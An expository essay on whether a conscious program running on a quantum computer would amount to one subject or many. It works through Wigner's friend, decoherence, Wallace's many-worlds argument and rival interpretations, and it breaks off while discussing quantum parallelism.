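# Whether a quantum computer running a mind would contain many conscious subjects

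## Superposition, decoherence and what is meant by a subject

A quantum computer's memory can be in a superposition, which is a combination of several definite states at once. Suppose a conscious mind could run as a program on such a computer, and the program reads a bit that is in a superposition of 0 and 1. Before the reading there is one mind. Afterwards the machine's state has two parts, one in which the program has read 0 and one in which it has read 1. How many minds are there now? If an engineer then runs the program backwards until the two parts no longer differ in anything the program remembers, how many minds were there in between?

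The question grew out of a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. Wigner's friend measures a quantum system inside a sealed laboratory, while Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory, including the friend, as one quantum system. The friend expects to see one definite result, but Wigner's equations describe both a friend who saw one result and a friend who saw the other. Nobody could control a human precisely enough to test the difference, so later authors replaced the friend with a program. David Deutsch did so in 1985, in a proposal that, according to Violaris (2023), in *A physics lab inside your head*, also contained the first description of a universal quantum computer. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón, Ghafari and colleagues (2019), in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, saw good reason to think that quantum mechanics would allow the necessary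 control over an AI algorithm living in a simulated environment. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, named the imagined being QUALL-E and gave it human-level intelligence.

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, replied that their assumptions leave the number of friends open. There might be one friend before the experiment, two after she makes her observation, and one again after Wigner makes his. Kent offered this as one picture among several. It differs from many worlds because he had in mind a single world that temporarily contains two friends.

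### Amplitudes and interference

A qubit, the unit of quantum memory, is a physical system with two distinguishable states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. Its general state is a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the complex numbers a and b are called amplitudes. The squared size of an amplitude is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give weights of 0.36 and 0.64. In ordinary quantum mechanics, each weight is the probability of getting the corresponding result when someone measures the qubit (the Born rule). Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, and most of what is strange about quantum computers comes from that difference.

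An isolated quantum system changes according to the Schrödinger equation. This change is linear, meaning that each component of a superposition develops exactly as it would have alone, and the results add up. It is also unitary, meaning that the total weight stays at 1 and the change is reversible. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (McKeever and Nazir, 2026) lists this rule among the postulates of the theory, alongside a very different rule for measurement, under which the state jumps irreversibly to the observed result. The measurement problem is the question of why measuring devices should follow a separate rule when they are physical systems too. The interpretations of quantum mechanics are largely rival answers to this question.

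The simplest demonstration of interference uses an operation on one qubit, the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying the gate once to |0⟩ and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin toss. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time, whereas two coin tosses in a row would still leave a random result.

The qubit can reach |1⟩ by two paths. The path through |0⟩ has amplitude 1/√2 × 1/√2 = +1/2, and the path through |1⟩ has amplitude 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2, so they cancel. The two paths to |0⟩ have amplitude +1/2 each and add up to 1, so a final measurement always gives 0. This adding and cancelling is called interference, and a superposition is coherent if its components can still interfere. Interference also rules out the easiest alternative to superposition, which is that the first gate put the qubit into either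 |0⟩ or |1⟩ and nobody knows which. In that case, a measurement after the second gate would give 1 half the time.

### What happens when a program reads the qubit

Call a program a mind-program if it would be conscious when running on an ordinary computer. Let it start in a state R, ready to read. If the qubit is |0⟩, the program ends up in a state M0, in which its memory contains a 0; if the qubit is |1⟩, it ends up in M1. At its barest, the reading is a single controlled-NOT gate, an operation that flips a memory bit when the qubit is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. Linearity then settles what happens to a superposed input:

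(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 · |R⟩ → (|0⟩|M0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩)/√2

The qubit and the program are now entangled, which means that only the pair has a quantum state of the kind each had before. M0 and M1 include whatever the program goes on to compute because of what it read, as well as the bit in its memory. Kent makes this point about human copies, saying that even if two of them differ only in having seen a 0 or a 1, their later moods and behaviour should subtly diverge.

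If we now apply the second Hadamard gate to the qubit and leave the program alone, one path to |1⟩ ends in |1⟩|M0⟩ with amplitude +1/2 and the other in |1⟩|M1⟩ with amplitude −1/2. Those are different states of the machine, so the amplitudes cannot cancel and the interference disappears. The qubit comes out as 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Violaris gets the same result with a single-qubit detector, which shows that the effect has little to do with consciousness. It is enough that the detector's state differs between the two paths, even if nobody looks at it.

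The operator can get the interference back by running the program in reverse. Each step is reversible, so she applies the inverses, starting with the last step. The component |0⟩|M0⟩ returns to |0⟩|R⟩ and the component |1⟩|M1⟩ returns to |1⟩|R⟩, which leaves the qubit in its old superposition and the program ready to read. A second Hadamard gate now produces 0 every time. Programmers call this uncomputing and use it routinely to clear intermediate results out of a quantum computer's memory. (Ordinary programs can't simply run backwards because they overwrite their memory, but a programmer can rewrite them to keep enough information to retrace every step.) For a mind-program, the intermediate results would include its memory of having read the qubit and every thought that followed.

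Violaris notes that if anything outside the program and its qubit holds information about which result the program read, no operation on those two alone can reverse the reading.

### Decoherence in numbers

Suppose the record leaks because a stray photon leaves the chip in a state that depends slightly on whether the program read 0 or 1. Physicists quantify this dependence by the overlap between the photon's two possible states, which is 1 when the states are identical and 0 when a measurement could tell them apart with certainty. *Quantum Decoherence* (Schlosshauer, 2019) shows that the visibility of interference equals the overlap between the two states of the environment. When many particles each pick up a trace separately, their overlaps multiply, so N particles with an overlap of 0.9 each reduce the visibility to 0.9^N.

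The effect is easy to follow in the two-Hadamard experiment. The operator uncomputes the program, applies the second gate and measures the qubit. Without a leak she never sees a 1. With a leak she sees it with probability (1 − 0.9^N)/2:

| Particles carrying a trace | Interference remaining | Chance that the qubit comes out 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
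| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.49999 |

Any one of these particles is a poor record of what the program read, but a hundred together are an almost perfect one, and everyday objects leak information to far more particles than that. In many models, the overlap also falls exponentially with time as more of the surroundings become involved. The resulting loss of usable interference is called decoherence.

After the leak, the superposition still exists, but it belongs to the machine and the escaped particles together, and only someone who could operate on all of them jointly could reveal it. In practice nobody can collect the particles again, so physicists treat the process as irreversible. Decoherence also does not select one of the two states. Measurements on the machine alone now give the same statistics as if it were definitely in one of them and nobody knew which. Schlosshauer warns against concluding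 that it really is in one of them, because the machine by itself has no such definite state while it remains entangled with its surroundings. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) likewise cautions that suppressing interference does not explain why a measurement has the particular outcome it has.

Counting minds is also difficult because the factor 0.9^N shrinks smoothly and never reaches zero, while the number of minds seems to be a whole number. No physical change at any particular value of N marks the point where one mind becomes two.

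Decoherence is the main obstacle to building quantum computers, because the machine is useful only while its components can interfere. Engineers design qubits to interact with the environment as little as possible while still responding to control signals. They can also store information in combinations of states that a given kind of noise does not decohere, and use error correction to repair damage that has already happened. Brains and laptops have no such protection. Unlike any known mind, a mind-program on a well-built quantum computer could therefore read a superposed bit and think about the result at length without leaving any trace of it outside the machine.

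### Many worlds and its rivals

All of this is standard quantum mechanics, and Schlosshauer stresses that decoherence belongs to no particular interpretation. Interpretations differ, however, on what the two components are. On the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Hugh Everett, the quantum state is a complete description of reality and the Schrödinger equation applies to everything, including observers, so collapse never happens. When a measurement entangles an observer with a system and decoherence follows, the state comes to consist of components that no longer affect one another in any noticeable way, called branches. In each branch a definite result has occurred and the observer remembers it, so from the inside the branch looks like an ordinary world with a single history. Before decoherence there are only components, and whether a component can contain an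 observer is much less clear. The account of branches also has open problems. McKeever and Nazir list among them the meaning of probability when every outcome occurs, the lack of a sharp criterion for when branching happens, and the status of observers and their identity across branching.

The rival views give the opening question different starting points. Collapse theories change the equation. In the best-known one, as McKeever and Nazir describe it, each particle jumps at random to a narrow region about once in 10^16 seconds. A single particle therefore almost never jumps, but a large object in a superposition of two places contains so many particles that one jumps almost immediately, leaving only one outcome. Pilot-wave theory, also known as de Broglie–Bohm theory, keeps the whole wave but adds particles that always have definite positions, and these positions make up the actual outcome.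 Observer-relative views, such as relational quantum mechanics and QBism, hold that quantum states describe things relative to some system or express an agent's own expectations. The friend inside and the experimenter outside therefore need not share a single correct description, or perhaps even a single correct count of subjects.

The discussion below assumes the many-worlds interpretation unless another view is named. The question of how many subjects there are is hardest to avoid on that interpretation.

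### Subjects and functionalism

A subject is a thing that has experiences of its own. "Mind" and "observer" mean the same here. There are two subjects when there are two sets of experiences and no one has both. Similarity doesn't settle how many subjects there are. Kent borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a scanner makes a perfect physical copy of a man called Bob. If both men are fully functioning and conscious afterwards, Kent finds it natural to count one person before the scan and two after it, even though the two are exactly alike at first. But the two Bobs stand in different places and can live separate lives. The two components of a quantum computer's state share the same chip, so one of the ordinary reasons for counting two subjects is missing.

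Physicists often use "observer" far more loosely than "conscious subject". In some versions of relational quantum mechanics, a single photon can be an observer. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, require an observer to acquire information and then use it to determine what it does next. Wiseman and colleagues take having thoughts to be sufficient. Their "Friendliness" premise, as stated in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), attributes thoughts to any independent party that displays cognitive ability at least on a par with one's own. Kent objects that their reasons for their premises only work if "thoughts" means conscious thoughts. His standard is the right one for counting subjects, because neither a photon in a superposition nor a clever program with no experiences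 raises a question about the number of minds.

Functionalism is the view that to have a mind is to have the right pattern of causes and effects, whatever the material. Transistors or superconducting circuits would then do as well as neurons, provided that each state led to the same further states and the same behaviour. Many philosophers reject functionalism, and nobody has shown that it is true. If no program can be conscious, the machine contains no subjects at any stage, so we assume for the sake of argument that some programs can be.

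If each branch contains the whole pattern, a functionalist has an obvious reason to find a mind in each. The case is less clear for a coherent superposition, where the components can still cancel one another. Even the division into "read 0" and "read 1" depends on describing the machine in its computational basis, meaning in terms of definite strings of 0s and 1s, and other descriptions are mathematically possible.

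### The open, closed and reversed machines

Three versions of the same machine are enough to distinguish these cases. In each, the mind-program starts in state R and reads a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.

In the open machine, as in any computer on a desk, the result leaks into the surroundings. The program may print it on a screen, or the hardware may give off heat slightly differently for the two readings. The state becomes (|0⟩|M0⟩|E0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩|E1⟩)/√2, which has two branches. E0 and E1 are states of the surroundings with practically no overlap.

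The closed machine stays coherent. The program reads the qubit and keeps computing, perhaps for a long time, while the surroundings remain in the same state whichever value it read. The joint state of the qubit and the machine is (|0⟩|M0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩)/√2, and an operator could still make its two components interfere.

The reversed machine starts as a closed machine, and then the operator uncomputes the run. At the end, the qubit is back in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the program is back in R, and no record remains of what the program read.

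Very small versions of these machines already exist, though they don't run minds. Laux and Cavalcanti wrote three simple agents as reversible circuits and ran them on an IBM quantum processor. The first switches a device on or off according to what it has measured, the second uses one measurement to guess the result of another, and the third uses a measurement to decide how much to bet. The qubit that the agent measures is entangled with another, which a second experimenter measures separately. In some runs, the experimenter in charge of the agent asks for its result and takes it as her own. In others, she reverses the agent's measurement and then measures the qubit directly. If every observed event were a single absolute fact, and if free choices were uncorrelated with relevant events outside their future light cones, the correlations between the two experimenters' results could not exceed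 a certain limit. They exceeded it for all three agents. Most readers will attribute this to the agents being far too simple to count as observers in any demanding sense, and Laux and Cavalcanti do not claim that they are equivalent to human observers. For a human-level program, *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) cites an estimate of about 10^19 logical (error-corrected) qubits and a sequence of 10^14 operations.

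The closed machine and the reversed machine are in the same state from just after the program reads the qubit until the operator starts to uncompute. Anyone who counts two subjects in the closed machine during that time must also count two in the reversed machine, or accept that the number of minds at one time can depend on what an operator does later.

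## How decoherence would turn one observer into several

The open machine makes the strongest case for counting more than one subject, because in practice nobody can bring its components back together. Before the reading, nothing in the program's memory depends on the qubit's value, so there is one subject if the program is conscious. The reading entangles the program with the qubit, and the leak then entangles the surroundings with both:

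(|0⟩|M0⟩|E0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩|E1⟩)/√2

If the program prints its result, E0 and E1 soon include the screen, the light coming off it and the brain of anyone who looks. In *Probability and Nonlocality in Many Minds Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, Hemmo and Pitowsky describe a similar chain for a human observer, from an electron to a measuring device to the observer's brain.

None of this requires a quantum computer. A laptop running the mind-program would go through the same stages if it got its bit from a quantum random number generator, such as one that detects whether a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it. So if decoherence multiplies observers, it also multiplies programs on ordinary hardware and people who listen to Geiger counters.

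The final state has two components, each containing a complete run of the program. To get from there to two subjects takes some philosophy.

### Wallace's argument for two observers

The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2002), in *Everett and Structure*, supplied it in an argument with four premises:

1. The quantum state is a real thing and always follows the Schrödinger equation, so it never collapses.
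2. Macroscopic things, such as cats and computers, are patterns in that state.
3. Minds are patterns of this kind too. Whatever functions as an observer is an observer.
4. After decoherence the state contains two such patterns, one that has read 0 and one that has read 1.
5. Therefore there are two observers, and not one observer in an indefinite state.

The idea that things are patterns comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Tigers are real, though no fundamental theory of physics mentions them. A physicist could in principle predict a tiger's hunting by solving some 10^35 equations for its molecules, but nobody could do this in practice, and the solution would not explain why the tiger ate the deer. A zoologist does far better by talking about tigers, deer and camouflage. Wallace draws from this a test he calls Dennett's criterion, under which a pattern is a real thing if theories that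 include it are useful, above all for explaining and predicting. He writes that a tiger is "any pattern which behaves as a tiger."

He applies the test to Schrödinger's cat, which shares a box with a device that releases poison if an atom decays. We use what we know about cats to predict that the cat will probably jump back from the gas and then die if the atom definitely decays, and will probably stay asleep if it definitely doesn't. If the atom is in a superposition, linearity lets us combine the two predictions. Both rely on cat psychology, so each branch contains a cat by Dennett's criterion. The same reasoning applies to the open machine. To predict what it will print over the next hour in either branch, an engineer has to treat that branch as containing a running program with a particular memory.

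Wallace has a reply to the objection that this is still one machine in a contradictory condition. He argues that the particles are in a superposition but the cat is not. The particles that make up a cat could also make up a dead cat, a dead dog or a copy of Wallace's paper, and a quantum state can combine all of these. A cat is one of the patterns, and he thinks it is meaningless to say that a single pattern is in a superposition. On this view, the open machine's chip is in a superposition, but the two observers are not, and each has read one definite value.

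Functionalism extends the argument from cats to minds. If f0 is the process that makes up an observer who has read 0, and f1 the process that makes up one who has read 1, the final state realises both processes, so a functionalist finds two observers in it. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports a remark by Peter Byrne, Everett's biographer, that physicists took decades to warm to many worlds because you have to accept Dennett before you can accept Everett. You first have to believe that a mind is a computational process, and then look for such processes in the physical state. If one process has become two that no longer interact, you have found two consciousnesses. Someone who doesn't start from that belief can agree with every equation above and still ask whether anyone in the second branch is conscious.

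### When the second observer appears

Wallace's argument gives no exact moment at which one observer becomes two, because decoherence is gradual. In a 1990 critique of many worlds that Wallace quotes, Kent demanded an explicit and precise rule for what counts as a world. Wallace thinks this demand is too strict because patterns generally have blurred edges. For example, vibrations in a crystal often behave so much like particles that physicists treat them as particles called phonons. A phonon clearly exists if it decays slowly and doesn't if it decays too fast to behave like a particle, but no exact lifetime separates the two cases. Similarly, everyone accepts that mountains exist even though there is no exact boundary between mountains and valleys.

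Wallace therefore counts one cat before the measurement and two after decoherence. During the very short interval in between, no description in terms of cats fits. He rejects the question of what the split feels like for the same reason. Mental processes take far longer than decoherence, so no experience could be an experience of splitting. He compares this to an AI program running on an ordinary digital computer, where it would make no sense to ask what the program feels while a circuit is halfway between 0 and 1.

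This is a good answer for brains and laptops, but it depends on decoherence being much faster than thought, which might not be true on a quantum computer. Suppose the machine leaks one particle a minute, and each particle has the overlap of 0.9 used earlier. The interference then takes about 44 minutes to fall below one per cent. A mind-program running at human speed could have a long conversation in that time, and for much of the conversation Wallace's argument would not clearly settle whether there were one or two observers. He also stresses that the argument needs decoherence, because without it there would be no separate near-copies to identify. The argument therefore supports two observers in the open machine but does not settle how many there are in the closed machine.

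### Chalmers's shorter route

David Chalmers had already tried to explain, without decoherence, how a superposed brain could contain several subjects, in chapter 10 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He complained that Everett simply assumed that it does, and he thought that only a theory of consciousness could justify the assumption. Chalmers relied on the principle, quoted by Vaidman in *Discussion*, that if a system in a certain physical state carries out a computation, then a system in a superposition of that state with states orthogonal to it (perfectly distinguishable from it) also carries out the computation. He also held that consciousness arises wherever a system carries out the right computation. Together, these claims imply that a superposed brain gives rise to every experience that its components would have produced separately.

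The philosophers Alex Byrne and Ned Hall objected that the principle leads to contradictions, and Vaidman shows how with an ordinary computer. Let P be its state while it squares 5, and Q its state while it squares 10. Now consider two superpositions:

R₊ = (P + Q)/√2 and R₋ = (P − Q)/√2

By Chalmers's principle, a computer in state R₊ is squaring 5. Since R₋ is orthogonal to R₊, a computer in any superposition of the two should also be squaring 5. But (R₊ − R₋)/√2 is Q, the state of a computer that is squaring only 10.

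Vaidman's repair is to apply the principle only to states that are not already superpositions, which includes P but excludes R₊. But the mathematics alone doesn't favour P and Q over R₊ and R₋, so the repair needs a preferred way of dividing the state. Vaidman thinks Chalmers could take it from his theory of consciousness. Wallace takes it from decoherence, and claims only that if each component already belongs to a definite working process, the superposition realises all of those processes. This weaker claim avoids the contradiction and is enough for the open machine, but the case without decoherence needs another argument.

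### If the state collapses

Collapse theories reject Wallace's first premise. In GRW (Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber), the theory of random jumps described earlier, the open machine goes back to one component sooner if the result has moved more matter. If the result has moved a million particles, the average wait is 10^10 seconds, or about 300 years. If it has moved 10^23 particles, the average wait is a ten-millionth of a second.

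Decoherence can happen much sooner than the first GRW jump, since a few escaping photons may be enough to cause it. A functionalist who accepts GRW could therefore have Wallace's reasons for counting two observers in the interval between decoherence and the jump. When a person reads the computer's result on a screen, this interval is too short for a thought, so collapse theories leave one subject. The interval could be long if the machine leaks its result without moving much matter.

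The collapse is also not quite complete. Allori, Goldstein and colleagues (2009), in *Many-Worlds and Schrödinger's First Quantum Theory*, note that the losing components become extremely small but don't disappear, so one might argue that whatever they contained is still there. They reply that a jump also distorts these components, which badly disturbs how they develop afterward. This is the right sort of reply to a functionalist, who cares whether a pattern still works and has no obvious reason to care how small it is.

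Some collapse theories give consciousness a role. The physicist Richard Mould, in *Quantum Brain States*, accepts that decoherence leaves the whole superposition intact, and adds rules about which part of it is conscious. When an observer's brain enters a superposition, the new brain state is at first only "ready", which he describes as neither conscious nor unconscious. If a random process selects the component containing that state, the state becomes conscious and all other components vanish. Mould says his rules forbid Everett's multiple observers. He calls the rules ad hoc, and hopes that a future theory of brains will explain them. His reason for adopting them is that an observer has one experience before a detector clicks and another afterwards, which the Schrödinger equation alone doesn't describe. That is weak evidence against Wallace, since each of Wallace's two observers would also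 report only one sequence of experiences.

The main attraction of premise 1 is economy. Wallace points out that it requires no change to an equation that works and causes no conflict with relativity. In *The Wave Function*, the physicist H. Dieter Zeh adds that experimenters keep confirming superpositions in larger systems, including electric currents that flow both ways round a circuit at once. These results don't refute GRW, because it predicts very few jumps in such systems. But collapse theories make different predictions from ordinary quantum mechanics, so experiments could one day settle this part of the dispute.

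### If the state describes expectations

Aaronson traces observer-relative views of the quantum state back to Descartes. Someone who starts from her own consciousness, the one thing besides mathematics she can be certain of, wants a theory to predict what she will experience if she takes a given action. She accepts electrons in the theory if they help with the predictions, but she considers other versions of herself irrelevant at best. Aaronson thinks this starting point can lead to the Copenhagen interpretation, the older orthodoxy associated with Niels Bohr, or to its newer relative, QBism.

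A QBist operator who has not yet looked at the screen may write down the same final state as Wallace. To her, the state expresses the odds on what she will see, and she expects to find one program with one memory. She has no more reason to believe that there are two programs than a gambler weighing the odds on two horses has to believe that both will win.

Zeh replies that a superposition behaves like a physical condition, not a list of possibilities. When a neutron's spin is in a superposition of up and down, a magnet oriented along some particular direction will deflect it the same way every time. He also asks how quantum computers can be real if the superpositions they work with are mere information. These points don't force a QBist to count two minds, because a QBist can treat even a certain prediction as a very firm expectation. But the QBist gives up a neutral answer to how many subjects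 the room contains.

### Pilot waves and the empty branch

In pilot-wave theory, decoherence divides the wave into two separate parts, one for each reading of the qubit, and all the particles are in one of them. Physicists call the other part empty. If observers consist of particles, only one program has read the qubit.

In *Solving the measurement problem*, Brown and Wallace argue that the "empty" parts of the wave, those without particles, still contain cats, people and wars. They begin with a qubit that is definitely 0. The wave then has a single part, in which the program has read 0, and most physicists would say that the wave accounts for this result without any mention of particles. If the qubit is in a superposition, the wave has two parts, and each describes a program with a definite reading as well as the single part did. Placing the particles in one part doesn't change the other.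 David Deutsch had made the charge more bluntly, calling theories that add particles to the wave "parallel-universe theories in a state of chronic denial".

A defender could answer that the wave isn't a real thing. *Quantum Computing in the de Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Picture* (2010) observes that the objection depends crucially on the wave's reality, and that some pilot-wave theorists treat the wave as a kind of law governing the particles. Brown and Wallace find this hard to believe because the wave changes with time, could have been different, and has an enormously complicated structure. Physicists normally take those features as signs of a thing rather than a law.

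Valentini (2008), in *De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory*, agrees with them that the wave is real but defends pilot-wave theory. He says it is natural to regard people as built from the particles, because the theory began as a theory of how particles move. Other histories can be read off the wave, but that doesn't make them real. A charged particle in an electric field follows one path. The mathematics of the field also contains the paths it would have taken from other starting points, but nobody thinks the particle travels them. Likewise, a vibrating string's motion can be written as a sum of simple vibrations, but there is still only one string. Valentini also argues that, in realistic models and on the theory's own terms, the wave does not break up into localised pieces that follow alternative large-scale histories.

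These comparisons show that a mathematical component need not be a thing, but they are less convincing when the component contains a working program. The sum that describes a string has no parts that store memories and react to them, whereas an empty part of the wave has the entire organisation of the mind-program, step for step. Brown and Wallace note that the particles function in the same way as the part of the wave they are in, so a functionalist has no reason to say that only one of them has a mind. If only particles can have minds, the empty branches are full of beings that act as if they were conscious but are not. Valentini can consistently accept this, but he then needs a theory of consciousness in which it matters what a mind is made of. On such a theory the open machine contains one subject, while a functionalist who believes in a real pilot wave should count two.

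### Minds made of matter in space

The wave function assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the particles, so for N particles it is a function on a space of 3N dimensions rather than on ordinary space. This also makes people reluctant to find minds in it. Allori and colleagues do not see how such a function could give rise to tables and chairs unless the theory also specifies what matter there is in ordinary space.

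They then provide the matter, and get many worlds anyway. In their version, which develops Schrödinger's first interpretation of his own equation, matter is a continuous stuff. To find its density at a point, take each particle in turn, work out from the squared wave function how much of it belongs at that point, multiply by its mass, and add up the results. After decoherence the total density in the room of the open machine is:

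m = ½m₀ + ½m₁

Here m₀ is the density for a room in which the program read 0, and m₁ the density for one in which it read 1. If the two weights had been 0.36 and 0.64, those numbers would replace the halves. Both rooms occupy the same space, but neither affects the other because the Schrödinger equation is linear. The authors compare the result to a badly tuned television that shows several channels at once.

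They say that when an observer has read either a 1 or a 2, the theory contains two persons. They add that this is a statement about matter, and that inferring two experiences also requires assuming that a person whose matter is suitably arranged has the corresponding experience. Physicists have always made some such assumption, usually without mentioning it.

So requiring matter in space doesn't by itself reduce the number of observers, which depends on the kind of matter one adds. A density calculated from the whole wave function gives two programs, while particles with single definite positions give one. Wallace would say that both additions are unnecessary, because the wave function already has all the structure that a cat or a mind requires.

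### If functionalism is false

Aaronson mentions two alternatives to functionalism. The philosopher John Searle holds that brains are conscious because of their biological causal powers, which a computer running the same program would lack. The physicist Roger Penrose ties consciousness to quantum-gravity effects in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. On either view, the mind-program may not be a conscious subject.

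Rejecting functionalism does little to stop people from multiplying. Suppose Searle is right that running a program isn't enough for consciousness, and a human operator reads the computer's screen. If nothing collapses the quantum state, each of the two branches contains a complete biological brain, so an argument very like Wallace's counts two operators. (Penrose's view differs because he also believes that gravity makes the state collapse.) Wallace himself says that his approach can survive without functionalism, as long as observers are patterns in lower-level physics and the theory of mind allows some vagueness about which systems are observers. He adds that much of his argument also works on the weaker view, found in Chalmers, that consciousness always accompanies the right organisation as a matter of fact, even if that isn't what the word means.

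A theory of consciousness could undermine the argument more thoroughly by allowing one subject to be in a superposition of experiences. Wigner called that idea absurd because it seemed to leave his friend in a state of suspended animation. *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) describes ways to make sense of it. One is that the subject really is in a superposition of, say, seeing 0 and seeing 1, but has no experience of being in it. Another is that there is something it is like to be in the superposition, quite unlike any ordinary experience. Both options involve only one subject and reject the assumption that it has a single ordinary experience.

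Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts jointly constrain one another. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) applies the theory to a system of just two elements. According to the theory, the system's four possible classical states have the same amount of consciousness but differ in what the experience is like, as seeing a green screen differs from seeing a blue one. A superposition of the four is therefore a superposition of distinct conscious states. The paper leaves open how to interpret this superposition, so the theory does not yet determine whether there is one subject or several.

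For the open machine, the options with one superposed subject disconnect that subject's experience from everything the program says and does. In each branch the program will say, if asked, that it read a definite number and feels normal, and it will act accordingly for as long as it runs. Brown and Wallace make a related objection to non-functionalist theories in general, which is that if consciousness makes no difference to how matter behaves, nobody can study it from the outside. This is a serious problem, though philosophers who reject functionalism have usually been willing to accept it.

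### Infinitely many minds from the start

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer proposed in 1988 that the number of minds never changes, because it is infinite from the beginning. According to *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015), they had three objections to splitting worlds. Splitting seemed to create mass and energy out of nothing, probability was hard to make sense of in a theory where everything happens, and something had to determine which description of the state gives the worlds. Wallace answers the objection about mass by arguing that masses in different branches can't be added together, any more than a cat that weighs four kilograms in the morning and four in the afternoon weighs eight.

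Albert and Loewer first considered a simpler theory in which each observer has one nonphysical mind. The physical state never collapses, but when the brain enters a superposition, the mind goes at random into one of the components, with the usual quantum probabilities. This causes a problem when there is a second observer. Suppose the program reads the qubit and its mind goes to the 0 branch. The operator then looks at the screen, and her mind chooses independently. If the branches have equal weights, her mind has an even chance of going to the 1 branch. There she talks to what Albert called a mindless hulk, a program that answers sensibly and remembers reading a 1 although its mind is in the 0 branch.

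To avoid hulks, Albert and Loewer gave every observer a continuous infinity of minds, whose behavior Hemmo and Pitowsky describe. Before the reading, all the program's minds are associated with the state R. During the reading, each mind moves at random to M0 or M1, with the probability given by that component's weight, and nothing determines beforehand which it will be. Both components end up with infinitely many minds, so neither is a hulk. The open machine would thus contain infinitely many subjects at every stage, and the reading would sort them into two groups without creating any. The minds separate when the program's memory becomes entangled with the qubit, before anything leaks into the environment, so decoherence doesn't affect the number of subjects.

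The theory makes probability easy to understand. Each mind faces a real chance of seeing 0 or 1, just as it would in a world with only one outcome. The price is high:

- Minds are not physical things and follow a random law of their own, so the theory is openly dualist.
- Two minds in different branches could change places without any physical difference, which means that the physical facts don't fix which mind has which experience.
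- The theory has to specify which brain states go with which experiences, so it moves the problem of dividing the quantum state into the theory of mind without removing it.

*Constraints on Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2009) objects that the infinite numbers of minds don't match the probabilities. If the weights are 0.36 for 0 and 0.64 for 1, more minds ought to see 1 than 0. But the minds that see 0 can be paired off exactly with the minds that see 1, just as the points on a 36-centimetre line can be paired off with the points on a 64-centimetre line, so in that sense equally many minds see each result. The objection is correct against getting probabilities by counting minds. It doesn't apply to Albert and Loewer's own account, in which the probability is each single mind's chance of seeing a result, not a ratio between numbers of minds.

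They also claimed that their theory is local, meaning that nothing done in one place instantly affects another. Hemmo and Pitowsky think this is only partly true. Bell's theorem (a result about correlations between distant measurements) implies that if each mind's path were fixed in advance, the paths of some of one observer's minds would depend on what a distant observer chose to measure. Random paths avoid this strong influence, but Hemmo and Pitowsky argue that a weaker connection between the two observers' sets of minds remains. Allori and colleagues also count the theory as nonlocal, because the wave function still determines which distant results belong together even if the minds do not.

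The philosopher Michael Lockwood tried to keep the infinity of minds without the dualism. In his version, the physical state fixes everything about the minds, and a component's weight gives the proportion of minds associated with it. Hemmo and Pitowsky reply that he must then explain how a mind gets from one moment to the next. If its path is fixed in advance, Bell's theorem brings back the strong influences, and if its path is random, the physical state no longer fixes everything. The remaining possibility is that no mind lasts from one moment to the next and new ones appear with every experiment. Hemmo and Pitowsky say they cannot see what such a theory would explain.

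## Running a mind on many inputs at once

So far the closed machine has read a single qubit, which gives its state two components. An engineer could just as well supply twenty qubits, all starting in |0⟩, and apply a Hadamard gate to each. The qubits are then in an equal superposition of every string of twenty bits, and there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such strings. For n qubits the state is

(1/√2ⁿ) Σₓ |x⟩

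where x runs over all strings of n bits. Every extra qubit doubles the number of strings. With 300 qubits it is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Let each string be the number of a yes-or-no question in a very long list. The mind-program reads x and thinks about the question, which leaves its memory in the state Mₓ. It then writes down an answer f(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a single question the machine goes from |x⟩|R⟩|0⟩ to |x⟩|Mₓ⟩|f(x)⟩, so linearity gives

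(1/√2ⁿ) Σₓ |x⟩|R⟩|0⟩ → (1/√2ⁿ) Σₓ |x⟩|Mₓ⟩|f(x)⟩

The final state pairs every question with the answer the program would have given to that question alone. Deutsch (1985) derived a state of this kind in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* and called the method quantum parallelism. He pointed out that the run takes exactly the same time, memory and hardware as a run on one input.

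### The case for 2ⁿ subjects

The simplest argument for counting a subject in every component uses only this equation and functionalism. By assumption, the mind-program is conscious when it runs alone on question x. In the superposed run, the component containing question x goes through the same states in the same order, and each state leads to the next as it would alone. If consciousness depends only on that pattern of causes and effects, the component contains a subject who remembers being asked question x and no other. The memories differ between components, so no subject belongs to two components, and twenty qubits give 1,048,576 subjects.

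None of the subjects would notice the others. If the engineer's list includes the question "Are you in a superposition?", the program gives the same answer it would give on a laptop.

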